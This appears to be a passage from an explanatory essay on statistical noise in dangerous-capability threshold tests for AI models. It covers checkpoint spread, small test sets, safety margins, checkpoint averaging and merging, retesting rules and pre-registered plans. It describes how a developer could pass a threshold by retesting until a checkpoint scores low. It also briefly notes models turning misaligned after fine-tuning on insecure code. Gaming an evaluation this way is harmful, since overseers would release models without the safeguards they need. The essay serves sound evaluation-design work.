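In practice, scores from neighbouring checkpoints are usually more alike than scores from distant ones. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbours and halves with each further step, as in the earlier example, every pair has a correlation between 0 and 0.5, so the chance that at least one of the ten checkpoints crosses the threshold is between 0.49 and 0.76. *Moments of Maximum* (Finch, 2019) gives exact formulas for short series of this kind. The highest of three such scores averages 0.64 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.85 for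 three independent scores. In a very long series, the correlation hardly matters because most pairs of checkpoints are far apart.

The 1.8 points in the formula are the spread over a long stretch of training. If the developer instead calculates the spread from the ten checkpoints themselves, the result already leaves out whatever those checkpoints have in common, so multiplying it by √(1 − ρ) would count the correlation twice.

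### Small tests

The calculations so far assume that a test measures each checkpoint exactly, but some tests that developers use are far too small for that. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a set of 45 hard software problems with a threshold of 50%, averaged over ten trials, and the model solved 21 of the 45, or 47%. With 45 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 45) = 0.075, or 7.5 points

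That is about four times the checkpoint spread in the example. If the 1.8 points represent real differences in ability between checkpoints, a single score from one trial has a total standard deviation of √(1.8² + 7.5²), or 7.7 points. This table shows how the size of the test affects the decision when the run's true average is 48%:

| Questions | Standard error (points) | Total standard deviation (points) | Chance of a score above 50% | Band either side of the threshold (points) |
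|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 0.40 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.35 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.24 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.20 | 3.9 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.15 | 3.2 |

Verma considers 36 questions enough for a rough check and uses 500 to choose between checkpoints. But even with 500, the chance of a score above the threshold is nearly twice what it would be if scores varied only because of differences between checkpoints. The test needs about 770 questions for its standard error to be as small as the spread in scores across checkpoints.

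These standard errors apply if the policy is about a general ability. If it were only about the 45 problems, as in Sida Wang's example of a driving theory test with published questions, only the variation in the model's answers would matter.

That variation is smaller. The coding-agent tests described earlier had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points over 500 problems. With the same share of uncertain problems, a 45-problem test would have a standard deviation of 2.3 to 6.0 points for one trial and 0.7 to 1.9 points for the average of ten. Averaging ten trials would therefore reduce this noise to about the size of the checkpoint spread or less. When the score is used to estimate general ability, averaging would reduce the standard error only from 7.5 points to between 4.8 and 7.1, because every trial uses the same problems.

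Testing more checkpoints wouldn't reveal this error either, because twenty could all score close to 48% on a selection of questions that happens to be five points too hard.

The choice of questions can still inflate the highest of ten scores if different checkpoints succeed on different questions. Yang and Chen measured how strongly the choice of questions made the scores of five fine-tuned versions of a small model rise and fall together. The correlation was 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU. If ten checkpoints all had a true success rate of 48% and took the same 45-question test once, their highest score would average 57% with the lower correlation and 51% with the higher one. Late checkpoints of one run are probably more alike than separately fine-tuned models, so the smaller inflation seems more likely.

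These probabilities don't account for systematic errors. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide to deciding whether a measured item meets a limit, assumes that the user has already corrected for all known systematic errors. A change in test software that raises every score by three points would push the example run above its threshold, and repeating the test with the same software wouldn't reveal the error.

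### Choosing which score to report and which checkpoint to release

OIML's guide distinguishes the consumer's risk, the chance of accepting an item that fails the requirement, from the producer's risk, the chance of rejecting one that meets it. For a dangerous-capability threshold, the consumer's risk is the chance of releasing a model without safeguards it needs, and the producer's risk is the chance of delaying release or adding safeguards unnecessarily.

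Reporting the highest score errs towards caution. If a run averages 52%, a single checkpoint has a 13% chance of scoring below the threshold, but the chance that ten independent checkpoints all do so is practically zero. However, a run averaging 48% will trigger the safeguards about three times in four. For a safety score such as a refusal rate, the cautious choice is to report the lowest score.

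A threshold doesn't work if the developer can release whichever checkpoint falls below it. Suppose the run averages 52% and the developer tests checkpoints until one scores below 50%. If the scores are independent, this takes 7.5 checkpoints on average, and 30 are enough in about 99% of cases. Even if the run averages 53.6%, the developer has an even chance of finding a checkpoint below the threshold among 30. This can also happen unintentionally, because a developer who fails a test, makes a small change that doesn't affect the ability, and tests again will eventually pass by chance.

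If the low score came from measurement noise, the released checkpoint will probably score higher if retested. If it came from real changes in the answers to particular questions, the checkpoint may keep its low score on this test but lose most of the difference on new questions, as Chang and colleagues found for checkpoints chosen for their high scores. The release would comply with a policy that applied only to this checkpoint's score on this test, but not with a policy about what the model can do.

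The outcome also depends on which side has to prove its case. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) compares three rules for approving a new version of a model. Applied to a run that averages 52%, with one score and 95% confidence, they give very different chances of release without safeguards:

| Release without extra safeguards if | Score needed | Chance of release |
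|---|---|---|
| the score is below the threshold | below 50% | 0.13 |
| the score doesn't prove that the run is above the threshold | below 53% | 0.70 |
| the score proves that the run is below the threshold | below 47% | 0.003 |

A developer that reports "no significant evidence" of a dangerous capability may be using the rule with a 70% chance of a wrong release. Noisier tests make that rule easier to pass because they make danger harder to prove.

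### Gains between model generations

A six-point band matters little if each new model gains 20 points. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a compilation of Anthropic's published results, lists the scores of nine Claude models on SWE-bench Verified. Each of the early gains was larger than the last four combined, which totaled 8.7 points. The last five scores, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, were 72.7, 74.5, 77.2, 80.9 and 81.4%, an average gain of about 2.2 points per model.

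If a threshold could fall anywhere in the range that the models pass through, then

expected number of models in the band = width of the band / gain per model

When scores rise 9 points from one model to the next, a six-point band contains 0.7 models on average, so a threshold usually separates successive models clearly. When they rise 2.2 points, the band contains 2.7 models. For example, two of the last five models would have been within three points of a 77% threshold. A 45-question test has a 25-point band, which would contain about eleven models on average at the same 2.2-point gain.

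Two successive models can also land on the wrong sides of a threshold relative to each other. If their true averages differ by 2.2 points and each has a checkpoint spread of 1.8, the weaker model has about a one in five chance of getting the higher score. For the half-point gain between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the chance would be 42%. (The real spreads of these models are unknown.)

Gains per model are small partly because releases are frequent. The last five Claude scores rose by an average of about one point a month over nine months. At that pace, a developer's models would take about six months to pass through the six-point band, and releasing them more often would only increase the number of uncertain decisions in that period.

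## What makes a threshold decision more reliable?

If a run averages 48% on a test with a 50% threshold and its scores have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, a single score can easily lead to the wrong decision. Averaging, longer tests and finer scoring reduce the noise. Safety margins and rules about retesting limit the harm from the noise that remains.

### Averaging scores over checkpoints

The cheapest remedy is to test several late checkpoints and average their scores. If the scores vary independently, an average of five has a standard deviation of 1.8/√5, or 0.8 points. Correlation between checkpoints makes averaging less effective. Wang and colleagues give a formula for averaged weights that works equally well for averaged scores:

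variance of the average = (variance of one score / n) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ is the average correlation between two checkpoints. If it is 0.5, averaging five scores reduces the standard deviation only to 1.4 points.

Heineman and colleagues tested whether averaging checkpoints helps developers choose training data. They used models trained on 25 different collections of text. For each of the 300 possible pairs of collections, they checked whether models with 60 million weights ranked the two in the same order as models with a billion weights. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two sizes agree. For a 30-task average scored in bits per byte, averaging the last five checkpoints at both sizes raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3%, or by about seven pairs.

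The results for single tasks are less impressive. The paper reports improvements on all but two tasks, but its results show small falls on at least five. The mathematics and coding results didn't change, possibly because only one checkpoint had scores for those tasks. With ordinary scores instead of bits per byte, decision accuracy for the 30-task average rose from 62.2% to 77.3%, although no single task gained more than 2.3 points. Missing or extreme scores could explain this mismatch, as they could for the OLMo 2 averages, so the smaller gain is the safer estimate.

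Averaging can also make forecasts more accurate. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy under which developers behind the leaders would predict how much computing power would take a model past its thresholds. When Heineman and colleagues averaged the checkpoints of the small models used for such predictions, the prediction error for a 13-billion-parameter model fell on 20 of 30 tasks. On GSM8K it fell from 7.5 to 3.9 points, but on HumanEval it rose from 7.7 to 8.9.

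An average across checkpoints lags behind a rising score. If each checkpoint gains 0.3 points, the average of the last five is 0.6 points below the latest score. For a dangerous capability, this lag is unsafe because it could put a model below the threshold when its latest score is above it. An average also describes the run rather than the one checkpoint that the developer releases.

### Averaging weights

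A developer can instead merge several checkpoints into a new model by averaging each weight across them. Nishida and colleagues merged between 2 and 20 neighbouring checkpoints of their 13-billion-weight model. For several of the numbers of checkpoints they tried, the standard deviation of the overall score fell from 0.6 points to between 0.4 and 0.5. For one of them, the standard deviation on exam questions fell from 2.1 points to 1.6.

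Their explanation starts from the fact that late checkpoints are close together, so the merged model's score should be close to the average of the separate scores. When the window moves forward, one checkpoint enters and one leaves:

change in merged score ≈ (score of the one entering − score of the one leaving) / n

With 20 checkpoints in the window, a 4-point difference between those two moves the merged score by only 0.2 points.

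But merged models also tend to score higher than this approximation predicts. With one window size, the mean question-answering score rose from 57.9% to 59.2%. Wang and colleagues found that a merged model can outscore every checkpoint that went into it, likely because the average lies nearer the minimum of the loss than the separate checkpoints scattered around it. Every checkpoint could therefore score below a dangerous-capability threshold while the merged model scores above it.

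If a developer merges five checkpoints to get a steadier score but then releases only the last of them, the score doesn't measure the released model, because the merged model has different weights.

Nishida and colleagues also combined several checkpoints' answers to each multiple-choice question by voting. This made the scores more stable too, but it requires running every checkpoint in the vote, and the score applies to the combined checkpoints, which nobody would normally release.

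Wang and colleagues combined merging with pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. They measured stability with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one:

| Model | Method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Ordinary test | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 1B | Merging 5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
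| 1B | Pass@16 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 1B | Both | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 4B | Ordinary test | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 4B | Merging 5 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 4B | Pass@16 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4B | Both | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 8B | Ordinary test | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 8B | Merging 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
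| 8B | Pass@16 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 8B | Both | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The paper gives the 1B average for pass@16 as 0.562, but the four values average 0.71. The misprint makes pass@16 look worse than an ordinary test, although it was better on average.

Merging raised τ in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and test, pass@16 raised it in 8, and using both raised it in 11. But pass@16 lowered the 4B model's τ on GSM8K from 0.80 to 0.66, and the 1B model's τ on HumanEval was higher with merging alone than with both methods.

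On a wider set of 14 benchmarks, merging four checkpoints raised τ on all except MMLU. Merging twelve gave a lower τ than merging eight on 10 of the 14, but this is weak evidence that large windows hurt. Most of the τ values for twelve are multiples of 1/36, which suggests they were computed from only nine merged models. With nine scores and no trend, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.27.

Developers also can't use these gains to work out how much smaller a safety margin could be, because τ isn't measured in points. Part of the smoothness comes from overlap, since neighbouring models that each merge five checkpoints share four of them. Their scores therefore rise more smoothly than those of separate models with the same amount of noise.

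### Allowing many attempts

Pass@16 measures a different ability from a single-attempt score, because small chances of success add up over repeated attempts. A model with a 10% chance on every problem scores about 10% with one attempt and 81% with 16. The higher figure matters if an attacker can try 16 times and recognise the right answer. But a 50% threshold set for single attempts has no clear meaning when applied to pass@16.

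Pass@16 can also be noisier than a single attempt. Wang and colleagues generated 16 answers per problem, so each problem's pass@16 result was either a pass or a fail. For a problem the model has a 5% chance of solving on each attempt, that result has a standard deviation of 0.50, compared with 0.22 for one attempt. Averaging the same 16 attempts reduces the standard deviation to 0.05 and still measures single-attempt ability, so it is a better use of the computing power when the threshold is about single attempts.

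On multiple-choice tests, giving a model extra attempts mostly rewards guessing. Four random guesses among four options include the right answer 68% of the time. On CMMLU, a broad Chinese exam, τ was 0.91 when the model gave only its most likely answer and 0.30 when it had four attempts. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend repeated attempts only for tasks where the model writes out its answer.

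Pass@16 helped predict the effect of later training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 12 small models in the same way and compared their rankings before and after. Of the 66 pairs of models, 33 changed order with ordinary scores, which is no better than chance, compared with 15 with pass@16.

### Longer tests

Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets of questions from six benchmarks to see how much test size matters. Adding questions improved all six up to about 1,000 questions, but some gained little after that. AutoBencher, a set of 33,000 multiple-choice questions written by a language model from Wikipedia articles, was the noisiest of the six between checkpoints. A subset of 300 questions from ARC Easy, an easier set of school science questions, gave steadier scores than AutoBencher.

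Adding similar questions to a benchmark can't average out a change that affects all of their answers. OLMo 2 13B scored about 52% on AutoBencher's 33,000 questions, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points across late checkpoints. If the answers had changed independently, the standard deviation would have been at most √(0.25/33,000), or 0.28 points. Many answers must therefore have changed together, which explains why having so many questions didn't make the score more stable.

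A thousand questions may be too few for a threshold on a general skill, because at a score near 50%, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Halving that error takes 4,000 questions, and tests for rare failures can need many more.

Removing noisy questions can also make a decision more reliable. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios gave decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than using all 57. Some of the noise may come from faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, so the link is modest. For a safety test, correcting faulty questions is better than dropping a noisy subject, because that subject may be the one that covers the danger.

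### Scoring the probability of the right answer

Bits per byte, which is based on the probability of the correct answer, raised small models' signal-to-noise ratio on mathematics tests and made them better guides to large models. When Heineman and colleagues used models with 150 million weights to predict the ranking of billion-weight models on GSM8K, using bits per byte raised decision accuracy from 46.0% to 76.7%.

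To use such a measure for a threshold, a developer has to translate it into a success rate. Heineman and colleagues do this with an S-shaped curve:

success rate = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

L is the loss on the correct answers, and the other constants come from fitting the curve to models with known scores. A developer could use the curve to find the loss that corresponds to 50%. But the curve doesn't always predict well. For SQuAD, a reading test, the relative error in predicting a larger model's result was 27.8% with bits per byte and 7.6% with the ordinary score. A curve fitted to base models may also stop working after post-training.

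The method needs a known correct answer, which few agent or safety tests have. An agent can repair a program in many ways, and a model can word a refusal in many ways, so the probability of one particular text is a poor measure of whether the model will succeed or refuse. The method is better suited to deciding when to run fuller tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, suggests tracking how well a model predicts scientific and technical text during training, since this can be informative before ordinary benchmarks become useful.

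### Leaving a safety margin

Measurement science has standard rules for deciding whether an uncertain measurement meets a limit. OIML's guide defines a guard band as the safety margin between the limit and the highest measured value that still passes. ISO/IEC publishes the same text as part 4 of *Uncertainty of measurement*. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, gives worked examples in *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), including rules that pass an item only if the chance of a false acceptance is below a chosen maximum.

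For a single upper limit and normally distributed errors,

highest accepted score = threshold − z × standard error

where z depends on the confidence required. For 95% confidence z is 1.64, so a standard error of 1.8 points gives 50 − 1.64 × 1.8, or 47.0%. Only scores below 47% count as being under the 50% threshold.

The cost is more false alarms, in which a model truly below 50% triggers safeguards or a delay:

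| Rule | Scores accepted | Model truly at 50% passes | False alarm at a true 48% | False alarm at a true 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | below 50.0% | 50% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 90% confidence | below 47.7% | 10% | 57% | 7% |
| 95% confidence | below 47.0% | 5% | 70% | 13% |
| Two standard errors | below 46.4% | 2.3% | 81% | 22% |
| 99% confidence | below 45.8% | 1% | 89% | 33% |

OIML's guide cites one international standard whose default margin is two standard errors. It also warns that using a margin to reduce wrong acceptances increases wrong rejections, and vice versa. In its example, 90 of every 100 resistors a factory makes meet the specification. With a small margin, the inspection wrongly rejects 7 of those 90 and passes about one of the 10 bad ones.

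A less noisy score needs a smaller margin, which causes fewer false alarms. If the developer halves the standard error to 0.9 points, scores up to 48.5% pass under the 95% rule, and the false-alarm rate for a model with a true score of 48% drops from 70% to 28%.

The margin also has to allow for uncertainty in the noise estimate. The guide describes a laboratory that estimates its measurement error from ten samples and uses a factor of 1.83 instead of 1.64. For our threshold, the larger factor would lower the highest accepted score from 47.0% to 46.7%. With five results, the factor would rise to 2.13 and the limit would fall to 46.2%.

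A margin can also sit above the limit. In the guide's example of speed enforcement, police issue a ticket only above 107 km/h so that they can be 99.9% confident the driver broke the 100 km/h limit. That protects drivers from false accusations, but for a dangerous capability the margin should be below the limit.

METR's template builds in a margin by having the developer publish two scores. The "hazardous capability indicator" is the developer's best estimate of how a model at the danger level would score. The "early warning threshold" is low enough that the developer is confident a model scoring below it hasn't reached that level. The template leaves both numbers blank, so a developer would still have to justify the gap between them.

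A margin based on the standard error covers only random variation. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends a margin for better prompting and tools, because users may get more out of a model after release than its developer did. Repeating the evaluation with the same set-up can't show how large this extra margin should be.

### Repeating tests near the threshold

Models far from a threshold don't need many tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers running part of a benchmark first, then all of it if the early results come close to a level of concern. This saves effort, but the developer has to decide in advance how to combine the results.

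Suppose a model's true score is exactly 50% and the standard error of 1.8 points is all measurement noise. The chance of scoring below 47% is 5% on a single test, but 14% if the developer may test three times and keep the lowest score. Averaging every result removes most, but not all, of this problem. Suppose the developer requires 95% confidence to accept the model, and runs three more tests if the first falls short, then applies the same requirement to the average of all four. The total chance of a wrong acceptance is about 9%.

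To keep the total within 5%, the developer can allow 2.5% at each stage:

1. Accept the model if the first score is below 46.5%.
2. Otherwise run three more tests and accept it if the average of all four is below 48.2%.

This rule lowers the false-alarm rate for a model truly at 48% from 70% to 37%. Such a model needs 3.4 tests on average, while one at 45% needs 1.6. The improvement depends on the repeat tests being independent, so the rule doesn't reduce errors that all four tests share.

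### Fixing the checkpoint and the plan in advance

Safety margins don't help if the developer can search for a checkpoint that passes. The developer should therefore name the checkpoint before seeing its score, or fix a rule such as "the last checkpoint of the run". It should also state in advance the questions, the number of attempts, how to calculate the score and when to retest.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers already record such plans, but warns that doing so is sometimes undesirable because testers often discover flaws in a test only while running it. That is a good reason to allow changes to the plan, but not to skip it. A developer can publish the original plan, the change and the results under both versions, so readers can see whether the change affected the decision.

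Testing often has to start before the final checkpoint exists. Some developers are exploring testing a nearby snapshot, then using automated checks to confirm that later changes to the release candidate stay within acceptable bounds. The Frontier Model Forum calls these techniques "not yet reliable" and reports that developers make cautious estimates of how much capabilities might change. One obstacle is noise, which makes small changes hard to detect. If each test has a standard error of 1.8 points, developers need about 13 tests of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point change at 95% confidence.

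METR's template requires a new assessment when a model has at least four times the effective computing power of the last model assessed, and at least every six months. Effective computing power counts improvements in training methods as well as computing power. The computing power trigger is sensible for a new generation of models, but fine-tuning can change behaviour with a tiny fraction of the original computing power. In the experiments with insecure code, some models became misaligned within about 40 training steps.

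A developer should retest after any further training, though a short test can be enough for a small change. If the score on that test is close to the threshold, or the training was meant to improve a relevant skill, the release candidate needs the full assessment again.
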